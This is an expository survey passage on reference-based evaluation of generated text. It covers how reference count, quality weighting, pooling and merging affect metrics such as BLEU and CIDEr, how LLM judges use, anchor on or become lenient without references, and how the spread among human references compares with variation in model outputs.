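*LCEval* (Sharif, White and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar rise and fall in image captioning. The metric is a small neural network trained to tell human captions from machine-written ones, using similarity scores as input. Several of these scores come from the closest reference only. Sharif and colleagues tested how often the network picked the better of two captions, with up to 50 human references per image. Its accuracy rose from 74.0% with one reference to 80.4% with 12, then declined. For pairs of correct, human-written captions, it rose from 57.0% to 65.3% before declining.

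Sharif and colleagues attribute this poor use of large reference sets to taking the maximum score across references, which makes a match with a low-quality reference more likely as the set grows. *CIDEr* (2014), which introduced a captioning metric that averages over references, had already given the same explanation for BLEU. Its own metric kept improving up to about 50 references. When Sharif and colleagues retrained their network with the mean or the minimum in place of the maximum for some of the inputs, it also made better use of large sets.

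The explanation is probably right in part, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. In the same test, BLEU kept improving up to 50 references, although it also uses a maximum. The network was trained on a dataset with five captions per image, so 50 references may have produced higher similarity scores than those in its training data. The benchmark also favours averaging, because its human judges chose whichever caption was more similar to another person's caption, so an unusual but accurate caption would lose to a typical one. For a judge that should accept unusual answers, removing weak references is better than averaging them with the rest.

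### Weighting references by quality

One can keep a weak reference and record how weak it is. *ΔBLEU* (Galley, Brockett and colleagues, 2015) does this by incorporating human ratings of the references into BLEU.

Ordinary BLEU already has its own way of handling several references. It looks up each run of words from the candidate in all of them, so different parts of a candidate can match different references. For one prompt and single words, let $c(g)$ be the number of times the word $g$ occurs in the candidate, and let $m_j(g)$ be the smaller of $c(g)$ and its count in reference $r_j$. The precision is

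$$p = \frac{\sum_g \max_j m_j(g)}{\sum_g c(g)}.$$

In ΔBLEU, each reference also has a weight $w_j$ between −1 and 1, which comes from people's ratings of it as a reply:

$$p_\Delta = \frac{\sum_g \max_{j:\, g \in r_j} w_j\, m_j(g)}{\sum_g \max_j w_j\, c(g)}.$$

A word in several references gets the weight of the highest-rated one. A word found only in a badly rated reference counts against the candidate, and a word in no reference adds nothing to the numerator.

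Suppose the answer is again "When was this song released?" and it has two references: "When was this break-in?", weighted 0.9, and the irrelevant "I love this song", weighted −0.7. Ordinary precision is 4/5, or 0.8, because it counts the match for "song" in the bad reference. The weighted numerator is $0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 - 0.7 = 2.0$ and the denominator is $5 \times 0.9 = 4.5$, so the weighted precision is 0.44. It would be 0.6 without the bad reference, so including a known bad reply makes the judge stricter.

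Galley and colleagues searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for replies given in similar conversations, rather than asking people to write references. Five crowdworkers rated how well each reply fitted its new context. For the message "i can imagine their disappointment", the original reply, "they were very disappointed!!!", got 0.6, and the borrowed "the weather in russia is very cool" got −0.7. The researchers also included the original message as a possible reply, which lets the ratings penalise a model for repeating it.

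They then compared the metrics with human ratings of seven reply systems. The figures are Spearman correlations, calculated over groups of 100 replies.

| References used | BLEU | ΔBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original reply only | 0.260 | 0.280 |
| Those rated 0.6 or higher | 0.343 | 0.405 |
| All | 0.318 | 0.484 |

Adding the weaker references made BLEU worse and ΔBLEU better. This is good evidence that a weak reference is harmful mainly when the judge doesn't account for its weakness. Most of the borrowed replies had positive ratings, and the negative ones added little. These correlations are for groups of 100 replies, which are much easier to score than single replies because accidental matches average out, so they aren't comparable with the correlations for individual replies in Gupta and colleagues' study.

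Weighting assumes that some valid answers are better than others and that raters can say by how much. This seems reasonable for advice or a factual explanation. But a low rating for a joke or a story may reflect the rater's taste, and the judge would then mark down everyone who writes in the style the rater disliked. References collected by a search and then rated also don't reflect the natural variability of people's replies, as Gupta and colleagues point out, so they would be a poor basis for setting a judge's tolerance.

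### Pooling the words of many references

BLEU matches each run of words separately, so an answer can get credit for parts of different references, even though such parts often don't make sense together. For example, each word of "Was anyone stolen?" occurs in at least one of the emergency references, so its single-word precision is 1. Counting longer runs helps here, because neither "was anyone" nor "anyone stolen" occurs in any of them.

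Pooling references doesn't always help in translation. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) found that BLEU scores for 22 submitted translation systems correlated no better with human judgments when computed with several references than with one. A system's score already combines many sentences, which may leave little for extra references to correct.

Pooling works surprisingly well on longer chatbot answers. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU on about 900 pairs of answers for which users had recorded a preference, using references written by language models. With five references, BLEU picked the preferred answer 74.2% of the time. Two existing large reward models, trained to predict such preferences, scored about 76% to 78%, and always picking the longer answer scored 65.1%. The quality of the references mattered more than their number. A single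 reference from a strong model gave over 72%, while one from a weak model gave 60.9%, worse than picking by length. Good answers to practical requests tend to share facts, numbers and formatting, so word matching can detect more overlap between them than between one-line replies.

*A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* (Imajo, Hirano and colleagues, 2025) pools far more references, scoring short Japanese answers to 50 school-curriculum questions, such as "What is renewable energy?", against 1,000 per question. To produce the references, Imajo and colleagues had three language models generate around a million answers per question, removed wrong ones with hand-written rules, and discarded any answer containing a five-character sequence found in no other answer. They then selected 1,000 answers of about 100 characters whose phrasing was representative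 of the rest.

The benchmark score is the average of three parts:

- "Fluency" adds up how common each run of one to ten characters in the candidate is among the references. A run that occurs in 60% of them adds 0.6. There is a penalty for going over 100 characters.
- "Truthfulness" is roughly the share of three-character runs that occur in the pool with a frequency of at least 0.5%. Rarer runs count as likely errors.
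- "Helpfulness" checks for required terms. An answer about superconductivity should mention temperature, resistance, zero and magnetism.

Across 50 models, the scores correlated at 0.99 with GPT-4o's ratings. A human-written answer scored 1.05, higher than any model, and the references averaged 0.85. The models that wrote the references had human answers to other questions as examples of style, which may have raised the human-written answer's score.

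The fluency part adds up how common each run is, which gives the same result as averaging the candidate's overlap over all 1,000 references. This works because short textbook answers about renewable energy cluster around a typical answer. The truthfulness part would penalise a correct fact that few of the references mention. The correlation of 0.99 is between average scores of models that differ greatly in ability, which is much easier to achieve than agreement on individual answers. Imajo and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested only questions with a constrained range of answers, and leave idea generation and multi-turn conversation for later work.

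### Merging references into one

In image captioning, references often describe different parts of the same scene, and one can join them into a single, more complete reference:

$$s_{\text{merged}}(y) = d(y,\; r_1 \oplus r_2 \oplus \dots \oplus r_n),$$

where $\oplus$ adds only what the earlier references lack. Suppose one person writes "A man throws a stick" and another writes "A dog runs on grass". The candidate "A man throws a dog a stick" has four content words. Three of them occur in the first reference and one in the second, so its precision is 0.75 against one and 0.25 against the other. Against the merged reference it is 1, since everything in the candidate has support somewhere.

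Yi and colleagues base their captioning metric on this idea. They argue that taking the maximum or the average comes too late, because each comparison has already counted a difference of focus as an error. They therefore merge the references first. They start with a randomly chosen reference and compare its word embeddings with those of a second. If a word in the second has a best similarity below a threshold, they treat it as new and append it to the first. They repeat this with the remaining references.

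The final score is the product of two factors. The first is the average similarity of only those words in the merged caption that have a match in the candidate, with more weight on rare words. The second excludes common words such as "the" and penalizes the candidate for unmatched words in the merged caption, so leaving out most of the details still lowers its score.

Yi and colleagues tested the metric on 12 captioning systems, comparing its scores with how often people judged a system's captions at least as good as human ones. Adding the merging step raised the correlation from 0.822 to 0.867. In the full metric, careful merging reached 0.875 and joining the references with their repetitions left in reached 0.857, a difference that could be chance with only 12 systems. On individual captions from one dataset, the metric's agreement with experts was 0.481, against 0.393 for BERTScore. A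 version that matched exact words reached 0.471, so most of the improvement over BERTScore didn't come from better embeddings.

In a recent study, Chitale and colleagues compared training on separate references with training on merged ones. They used 36,537 research papers with several peer reviews each and 31,014 images with five captions each. A language model merged the references for each item, stating shared points once and keeping the better-supported claim where two conflicted. They then trained the same base model on a single reference per item, on all the references as separate targets, or on the merged version.

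People clearly preferred the results of merging. Researchers ranked four sets of reviews by how well they covered the original reviewers' points. The model trained on merged reviews had an average rank of 1.70, while the model trained on separate reviews came last at 2.98, behind the untrained model at 2.51. For captions, which annotators ranked on overall quality, the averages were 1.87 for merged references and 2.64 for separate ones.

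The automatic scores for the captions depended on how Chitale and colleagues used the references. The figures below are ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap as an $F_1$.

| Caption model trained on | Average over the five original captions | Score against the merged caption |
|---|---|---|
| Separate references | 0.411 | 0.404 |
| Merged references | 0.373 | 0.474 |

Averaging scores over the individual references and scoring against the merged caption rank the same outputs in opposite orders. Averaging penalises the longer captions for including details that any one person left out, while scoring against the merged caption favours the model that learned to write in that style. The human rankings and a metric that compares each caption directly with the image (0.839 against 0.814) both support the merged model, and neither depends on how the references are combined.

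Merging references works well for reviews and captions because several people are describing one object, and a fuller description is usually better. It works less well for conversation and stories, where good answers can contradict each other. "Yes, I'd love to" and "Sorry, I don't dance" are both good replies to an invitation, but a reply that combined them would be incoherent, and a metric like Yi and colleagues' could score it highly for covering both. Chitale and colleagues resolve such conflicts by majority, which avoids the incoherence but discards the minority answer. If four people accept the invitation and one declines, the merged reference is an acceptance, and the judge has no example of a polite refusal.

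## How language-model judges use references

A similarity metric compares a candidate only with the references. A language-model judge also has the prompt and knowledge from its training, so it could accept "Is anyone hurt?" as a reply to the emergency call even if every reference is a question about something else. Whether it does depends partly on how the evaluator tells it to use the references.

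### Facts, examples and resemblance

Evaluators usually paste the reference into the judge's instructions, beside the user's prompt and the candidate. They can ask for three different things:

- **Fact checking:** check the candidate's facts against the reference and ignore other differences.
- **Example of quality:** treat the reference as one good answer and ask whether the candidate is as good.
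- **Matching:** prefer whatever most resembles the reference.

Suppose the reference is "When was this break-in?" and the judge must choose between "Is anyone hurt or injured?" and "When did you commit this break-in?" The second reply accuses the caller of the crime. A judge that uses the reference to check facts will find that it contradicts neither reply, so the judge must rely on its own sense of what an operator should ask, and it should choose the question about injuries. A judge that treats the reference as an example of quality should choose the same reply, since it is also a short question that an operator needs answered. A judge that follows the matching instruction literally will choose the accusation, which has nearly the same words and topic as the reference. If this judge had to pass or fail the question about injuries without comparing it to another reply, it would fail the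 question for meaning something different from the reference.

Real instructions tend to mix these uses. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote two prompts for judges that choose the better of two outputs. In RefEval, they present the reference as a correct and successful answer, and tell the judge to check facts against it and learn from it what a good answer looks like. But they also tell the judge to compare "how closely an output matches" the reference and to discourage content that goes beyond it, which is a form of matching. In RefMatch, they ask the judge which output is more similar to the reference, and add that shared words don't count if an output fails to do what the user asked. That rule might stop a judge from choosing the accusation, but the judge could still prefer a mediocre question about timing to a good one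 about injuries.

### Checking facts

References help most clearly when a question has one right answer and the judge doesn't know it. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with worked answers, and added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models as correct or incorrect. Five of those models then judged the answers with no reference, a reference they had written themselves, or a human-written one.

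The table shows how well two of the judges agreed with the experts when choosing which of two answers was correct. The figures are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly itself? | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
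| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | no | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

A language model is poor at judging other models' answers to a question it can't answer itself, and it does even worse when it writes its own reference. A human reference mostly fixes this. With one, a small model such as Qwen 2.5 7B can judge better than GPT-4o can without one.

The correctness of the reference matters most. Krumdick and colleagues tested five judges on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Average agreement was 0.69 when the judges had human references and 0.61 when they had GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had confirmed were right. It was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question, and 0.21 with a human reference edited to contain a mistake. So an irrelevant reference did no harm, but a subtly wrong one was much worse than none. Wrong references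 are not rare, either. Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the existing benchmark, 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

These references also changed how lenient the judges were. Without a human reference, judges passed many wrong answers, particularly their own. Human references reduced both false acceptances and false rejections. Wrong references made the judges reject correct answers, although a judge occasionally noticed the mistake and overruled the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies how judges' own knowledge causes failures when they grade against a reference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant tendency for judges to favour their own answers once they had a reference. Krumdick and colleagues found that human references reduced this tendency but did not remove it.

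The result for wrong references suggests a risk for open-ended prompts. A judge that treats the reference as the only correct answer could misjudge a valid candidate with a different aim, just as it could misjudge a correct answer when given a wrong reference. Krumdick and colleagues didn't test this because they deliberately used questions with unambiguous answers.

### Generosity without a reference

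Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages with and without a reference answer, and found that they tended to pass incorrect answers without one. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of their verdicts in the most extreme case, and a comparison with human annotations on a subset suggests that the reversals were generally right.

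Numerical ratings have a similar problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings bunched near the top of the scale, because most responses look strong in isolation. The ratings also changed from one run to the next. If nearly every answer gets one of the top two scores, no pass mark can separate good answers from bad ones well.

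A reference can also make a judge too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with human ones on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, each of which had an official answer. People accepted 72% of the answers. The judge rejected 15% of those, but accepted only 3% of the answers that people had rejected. It sometimes failed answers that were consistent with the official one but less specific. Leniency therefore depends on the instructions and the reference as well as the model, so an evaluator can't measure it once and subtract it.

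Giving a judge answers of known quality can show how lenient it is on a particular prompt. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exam cases, uses three such controls per case: the case's own reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that gives the repeated facts a middling score is too generous. But the only good answer among these controls is the case's own reference solution, so they don't test whether the judge would accept a good solution that argues differently.

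### References as examples of quality

Shi and colleagues ran the broadest test of instructions for using a reference. Their judges were 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote most of the references. Each judge chose between two outputs for each of 1,385 items in five datasets, and saw every pair in both orders because judges sometimes favour whichever output comes first. Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge chose the output that people preferred.

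| Dataset | Items | No reference | RefMatch | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural (following instructions) | 100 | 83.4% | 84.6% | 86.8% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial (attractive answers that ignore the instruction) | 319 | 67.8% | 74.1% | 74.9% |
| MTBench (conversations) | 200 | 70.9% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| InstruSum (summaries with special requirements) | 411 | 71.0% | 72.9% | 74.5% |
| HREF (mostly classification, extraction and rewriting) | 355 | 75.4% | 80.4% | 82.7% |
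| Average of the five | | 73.7% | 77.7% | 79.1% |

The "no reference" column uses Shi and colleagues' own prompt, which is nearly the same as RefEval without the reference, so the 5.4-point difference is a fair estimate of what the reference and its instructions add. The instructions seem to matter a good deal. Two earlier prompts that included GPT-4o's reference but gave less guidance on using it reached only 74.0% and 74.8%. In one of these prompts, replacing the judge's own reference with GPT-4o's added 0.7 points.

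Weak judges gained the most. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen 2.5 14B's fell from 83.3% to 82.4%, contrary to the claim in the paper's appendix that every model improved. When GPT-4o judged with its own references, RefEval raised its accuracy from 86.8% to 87.6%, but RefMatch lowered it to 84.6%. A plausible explanation is that matching helps a judge whose own judgment is worse than the reference and hinders one whose judgment is already good. Judges in use at the end of 2026 are much stronger than any of these, so they may gain little on similar tasks.

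Better references can still help a strong judge. One of the researchers edited 23 of GPT-4o's references for the adversarial dataset without seeing the outputs to be judged, and GPT-4o's accuracy with RefEval rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. This overstates the benefit, because Shi and colleagues picked those 23 items from ones that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so the edited references could correct its mistakes there but not add any. The improvement for GPT-4.1, from 86.7% to 88.6%, is better evidence, because they didn't select the items based on GPT-4.1's mistakes.

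References also made the judges agree with one another more often, on 81.4% of items with RefEval against 76.6% without a reference. Some increase is inevitable when judges become more accurate. If two judges were each right with probability $p$ and made their mistakes independently, they would agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which rises by about six points when $p$ goes from 0.737 to 0.791. The observed rise of 4.8 points is no larger than this, so it isn't separate evidence that references help. Judges that read the same reference may also make the same mistake because of it, so their agreement on a verdict is only weak evidence that the verdict is right.

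All these tests compare two answers, and none tests a pass mark. Shi and colleagues had judges score single outputs from 1 to 5, and the reference raised average accuracy for the 11 open models from 67.8% to 73.6%. But they calculated this accuracy by checking which output in each pair got the higher score. A judge that scored every output one point too high would be just as accurate by this measure, as long as no score was capped at 5. The results don't show whether RefEval makes a judge stricter or more lenient, though its rule against content that goes beyond the reference would presumably make a judge stricter.

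The datasets also lean towards tasks on which people agree. Shi and colleagues left out HREF's brainstorming and open question-answering tasks, partly because they were too subjective, but a single reference should do the most harm on such tasks. They also used the judges to pick good and bad outputs for training two small models, and the models did better when the judges had references. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, rose from 67.5 to 73.1. Both models improved substantially on coding and maths, but the second, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, gained less on creative tasks, which is weak evidence that a single reference is less suited to subjective work.

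### Anchoring on the reference

Anchoring occurs when a judge treats one valid answer as the standard and penalises others for departing from it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured this by having a judge look for errors in news summaries. Showing the judge the original article improved its precision, the share of reported errors that were real, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. The reference alone didn't help, and balanced accuracy was 0.552 with it and 0.565 with neither text, where chance is 0.5. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

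The judge probably marked harmless differences between the two summaries as errors. If so, the reference made the judge stricter without making it better at finding mistakes. For a summary, the evaluator should give the judge the article to check facts against and use other people's summaries only as examples.

*RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a valid reference distracts the judge. A user asks for the correct word group for "Happy, Joyful". One response is "Happy -> Emotions" and the other is "Emotions", which people preferred because it covers both words. The reference, written by GPT-4, describes the words as synonyms. The judge, also GPT-4, criticized both responses for not mentioning synonyms, which it called central to the instruction, and chose the first response. It had made the same choice without a reference, so the reference changed only its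 reasons. But a judge that graded each response pass or fail on that criterion would have failed both.

Anchoring also penalises answers that are better than the reference. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEL*, collected professional writing, such as fiction, essays and reports, as references for a writing benchmark, then compared each text blind with outputs from three language models. In 10.5% of cases, a model's output won and replaced the professional text as the reference. An answer that improves on the reference will often contain something the reference lacks, which the judge is supposed to discourage under RefEval's rule against extra content.

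### Revising the candidate into a reference

*RevisEval* generates references from the candidates instead of using fixed ones. A language model revises the candidate to improve it, and the judge then scores the original with the revised version as its reference. "Is anyone hurt or injured?" might become "Is anyone hurt, and are you somewhere safe?", so the judge would no longer compare it with a question about timing. To compare two candidates, the model revises one, chosen at random, and uses the other for guidance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried revising a single text based on both candidates, but the model tended to combine them incoherently. Merging human references has the same problem in conversation.

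The table shows Spearman correlations between GPT-4's scores and human ratings.

| Task | No reference | Human reference | Revised candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 0.390 | 0.400 | 0.412 |
| Translating | 0.434 | 0.453 | 0.453 |
| Turning data into text | 0.495 | 0.490 | 0.509 |
| Writing story endings | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.353 |

For translation, where human references are already similar to the candidates, using a revised candidate as the reference offers no advantage. For stories, a human reference makes the judge clearly worse than no reference, while a revised candidate makes it slightly better. Human references did even more harm to a smaller judge, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for the task, lowering its correlation on stories from 0.317 to 0.104.

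In one of the stories, a two-year-old is eating an apple. In the human ending he chokes on it, while in the candidate's clumsy ending he brings apples from his class and drops them. People gave the candidate's ending an average of 3.8. GPT-4 gave it 1 with the human ending as the reference, 1 with no reference, and 3 when the reference was a revision of the candidate's ending that told the same story more fluently. Here the revised reference made the judge more lenient and brought its score closer to people's, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues don't report whether revised references raise scores in general.

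The judge may be too lenient, because any error that the reviser misses will remain in the reference and look correct to the judge. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs that tests whether judges notice factual and logical errors, revision raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 50.3% to 64.0%, so the reviser evidently catches many errors. But accuracy on the coding questions fell from 35.7% to 33.3%, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on maths fell from 69.6% to 64.3%. A revised candidate is also unsuitable for deciding how far valid answers may differ, because it is designed to stay close to the original candidate.

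### Several references

Several human references could reduce anchoring while keeping an independent standard. Paraphrases of a single reference are not enough. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried Tang and colleagues' method of paraphrasing one human reference ten times, and averaged GPT-4's scores over the resulting references. On stories, this raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.249 to 0.274, still well below the 0.333 GPT-4 achieved without a reference.

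Shi and colleagues tested two ways of using references written by different language models. In one, the judge chooses between the two outputs once for each reference, and the majority vote decides. In the other, the judge gets three references in one prompt and compares the outputs either with the set as a whole or with whichever reference matches best. The table gives average accuracy for the 11 open judges on four of the datasets, excluding HREF.

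| Method | LLMBar-Adversarial | Average of the other three | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefEval, one reference | 74.9% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| RefEval, voting | 74.8% | 80.3% | 78.9% |
| RefMatch, one reference | 74.1% | 77.9% | 77.0% |
| RefMatch, voting | 74.8% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| Three references in one prompt, overall similarity | 67.4% | 79.1% | 76.2% |
| Three references in one prompt, best match | 68.1% | 77.1% | 74.8% |

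Voting helps slightly. Putting the references in one prompt looks worse, mostly because of the adversarial dataset. The prompts with three references leave out RefMatch's detailed rules about doing what the user asked, which a judge needs when an attractive answer ignores the instruction. On the other datasets, considering overall similarity to three references did better than RefMatch with one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that several references in one prompt confuse a judge.

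The benefit of more votes levels off quickly. In a separate analysis with references from a pool of strong models, RefEval's accuracy was 81.4% with one reference, 81.8% with two (simulated), 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. The gains are probably small because strong models mostly give similar answers to these instructions, so another reference does little more than cancel an occasional mistake.

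When references differ in aim, majority voting could make a judge stricter towards unusual answers. In an invented example, a judge passes a valid answer only when comparing it with the 30% of references that share its aim, and passes a bad answer with 5% of references. The table shows the chance that each answer passes if the votes are independent.

| Rule | Valid answer passes | Bad answer passes |
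|---|---|---|
| One reference | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| At least three of five votes | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| At least two of five votes | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| At least one of five votes | 0.83 | 0.23 |

The majority rule rejects the valid answer more often than a single reference does, because most references were written with a different aim. Accepting an answer on one vote usually keeps the valid answer but also admits many more bad ones. Majority voting therefore has the same weakness as averaging similarity scores, and accepting on one vote works like taking the best match.

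An evaluator could instead show the judge all the references at once, explain that they illustrate how much good answers can differ, and ask whether the candidate would be acceptable alongside them. Given one acceptance and one refusal of the invitation to dance, the judge might infer that an excuse is fine too. Shi and colleagues asked only about similarity in their prompts with three references, so they did not test this use.

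## What the spread among references measures

Five people may answer a prompt in very different ways because it allows many good answers, in which case a judge should presumably accept a wide range of candidates. But their answers may also differ because one of them is bad or because the writers understood the prompt differently, or may only seem to differ because the judge that compares them is erratic. An evaluator therefore has to measure how much the references differ, and find out why, before using the differences to set a pass mark.

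### Pairwise distances and leave-one-out scores

*Spread* is the variation in scores when a judge scores references to the same prompt against one another. The most direct way to measure it is to compare every pair. If $d$ is a similarity between 0 and 1, the average distance among $n$ references is

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - d(r_i, r_j)\bigr).$$

The alternative is to treat each reference as a candidate and score it against the others, which gives its *leave-one-out score*. Any judge, including a language model, can produce these scores, and they are on the same scale as candidates' scores. The table shows them for four valid replies to the emergency call, computed as the $F_1$ of shared words.

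| Reference | Best match among the other three | Average over the other three |
|---|---|---|
| When was this break-in? | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Was anything stolen? | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Is anyone hurt or injured? | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Is anyone injured? | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The mean of the last column is 0.17, which is also the average similarity over all six pairs, so $D$ is 0.83. These two averages are always equal when $d$ is symmetric. The best-match scores have a mean of 0.52 and make the replies look much more alike, because each score counts only the most similar other reply.

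The standard deviation of leave-one-out scores can be misleading without their mean. It would be 0 if four replies had no words in common, since each would score 0, and also if all four were identical, since each would score 1.

Leave-one-out scores are also not independent, because they share references. The two questions about injuries are each other's best match, with a score of 0.75, and if we delete one, the other's score falls to 0. Five references give ten pairwise distances, and replacing one reference changes four of them. Ten distances are much weaker evidence than ten independent observations, so the usual standard error, which divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, can be badly wrong. For the average spread over a test set, an evaluator can get a fair confidence interval by resampling whole prompts, each with all its references. For a single prompt, the evaluator has little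 choice but to collect more references.

### How much people differ, by task

Giulianelli and colleagues measured production variability in translation, simplification, storytelling and dialogue with a framework that makes three comparisons for each prompt:

- **Human–human:** how far apart are two people's texts?
- **Model–model:** how far apart are two of the model's texts?
- **Model–human:** how far is a model's text from a person's?

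They compared each pair of texts on words, syntax and meaning, with distances from 0 to 1. The distance in words is the share of words across both texts that have no match in the other text. For syntax, they replaced each word with its part-of-speech tag and counted unmatched pairs of neighbouring tags. For meaning, they used the cosine distance between sentence embeddings.

The human–human comparison covered 500 sentences to translate, 2,000 to simplify, 759 story prompts and 1,028 conversations. Dialogue varied most on all three measures, and many pairs of replies shared no words. For example, people may answer "How is your day?" with "Fantastic, thank you!" or "I asked you first". Translation and simplification varied least, as expected when the writer has to preserve the content. Stories varied nearly as much as dialogue in words and meaning but nearly as little as translation in syntax,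 so whether storytelling appears highly varied depends on the measure.

They then sampled up to ten outputs per prompt from one model for each task. Two outputs of the translation model differed less than two human translations did, by 0.25 on words, 0.15 on syntax and 0.13 on meaning. The simplification model also varied too little, by 0.02 to 0.05. The dialogue model varied too much, by 0.06 on words and 0.04 on syntax. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the story model, a version of GPT-2, also varied too much, but on average it did so only on syntax, by 0.07. On words and meaning it was within 0.005 of the human level.

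The model–human comparison tests whether a model's text is about as far from a person's text as two people's texts are from each other, whereas the usual practice is to treat a smaller distance from a reference as better. A judge could apply the same standard to a candidate, which should then be far from most references when the references are far from one another.

Even two groups of people won't match exactly. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore split the human texts for each prompt into two groups and compared the groups' distances. They measured the mismatch as the average shift needed to turn one set of distances into the other. For the meaning of stories, the mismatch was 0.051 between two human groups and 0.096 between GPT-2 and people. For the wording of translations, it was 0.043 and 0.250. They couldn't do this for dialogue because five replies were too few to split, and most evaluators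 who collect references will have the same problem.

A model can also match human variability while writing badly, so a candidate at a normal distance from the references can still be a bad answer. In one conversation that ends with a marriage proposal, the dialogue model's distances fitted the human ones well, but its replies included "If you want to have a hug?"

### How the choice of references shifts results

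Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Sample Variance in Visually Grounded Language Generation*, calculated average leave-one-out scores for seven datasets of texts about pictures and videos. To make the scores comparable, they used five references per item, drawn at random where a dataset had more. The table shows four of the datasets. A higher score means people's texts are more alike.

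| Dataset | Task | BERTScore | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-50S | image captions | 57.3 | 89.4 |
| MS COCO | image captions | 54.4 | 86.1 |
| VATEX (English) | video captions | 49.0 | 64.5 |
| VIST | stories about pictures | 15.5 | 11.5 |

Visual storytelling had by far the lowest scores on all six metrics tested. This fits the distinction between describing a picture and inventing something about it.

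Scores for individual images are harder to interpret. Five captions of a man riding an elephant into a river got CIDEr leave-one-out scores of 225 to 277, while five captions of a traffic jam got 4 to 35. Yet the traffic captions also describe one scene, with phrases like "Heavy city traffic" and "Many cars stuck in traffic". Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to "elephant" and "river" being more common than "traffic" in the captions used to set CIDEr's word weights, but that seems backwards, since CIDEr gives common words less weight. A simpler explanation is that nearly everyone wrote "man" and "elephant", while the traffic captions mention taxi cabs, cars, a highway and a city street. Either way, the low scores mostly show that CIDEr is poor at matching paraphrases. An evaluator who took them as a sign that the task allows many different answers would make the judge far too lenient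 on captions of the traffic image.

The choice of references also affects a model's score. Zhu and colleagues scored one captioning model against 20 random selections of the available references for each number of references. The scores varied considerably with few references and less with more, and CIDEr varied most. Part of this decline occurs because larger selections overlap more. Any two selections of nine from VATEX's ten references share at least eight, so their scores can hardly differ. The variation with few references is still a concern, and 12 of 15 video-captioning datasets had fewer than three references per video.

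Another experiment kept the number of training texts fixed and compared using more pictures with using more references per picture. Captioning models did better with more pictures, but the storytelling model did better with more references. This suggests that the differences among the stories carry information about what a good story can be, while a fifth caption of the same scene adds little.

### Whether current models vary less than people

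The models in Giulianelli and colleagues' study are now very old. Recent work mostly finds that newer models vary less than people, even on open tasks, but this evidence can't be more reliable than the human baseline it uses.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. A model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. But the researchers collected no human answers to these prompts, so the figures don't show that people would have varied more.

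*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) tested what a similarity of 0.8 means. Among pairs of model answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20% to 32% were also above 0.8. Answers to one prompt share a topic and a format, which makes their embeddings similar even when their ideas differ. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition of ideas probably remains. When 15 newer models wrote metaphors for time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Nobody asked people for metaphors, though, and they may often choose rivers too.

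The best comparison of models with people uses stories. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) uses 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with two human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other. The short gap made it unlikely that either writer had copied the other, which was a worry with the older Reddit data. Ten models wrote two stories per prompt. Each comparison took one story and two others on the same prompt, and recorded which of the two was closer to the first in themes and events. An automatic method made most of these comparisons and agreed with human annotators 82% of the time.

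When one of the larger models wrote the first story, that model's other story was closer to it than one from a different source, usually 80% to 90% of the time. When a person wrote the first story, another person's story was closer to it than a model's only 30.8% of the time. The models seem to write near the middle of the range that human stories cover. The human stories all had at least 100 upvotes, and popular stories may be more unusual than most people's, so the comparison could exaggerate human variety. Asking the models to write something as different as possible from earlier stories did little to increase their variety.

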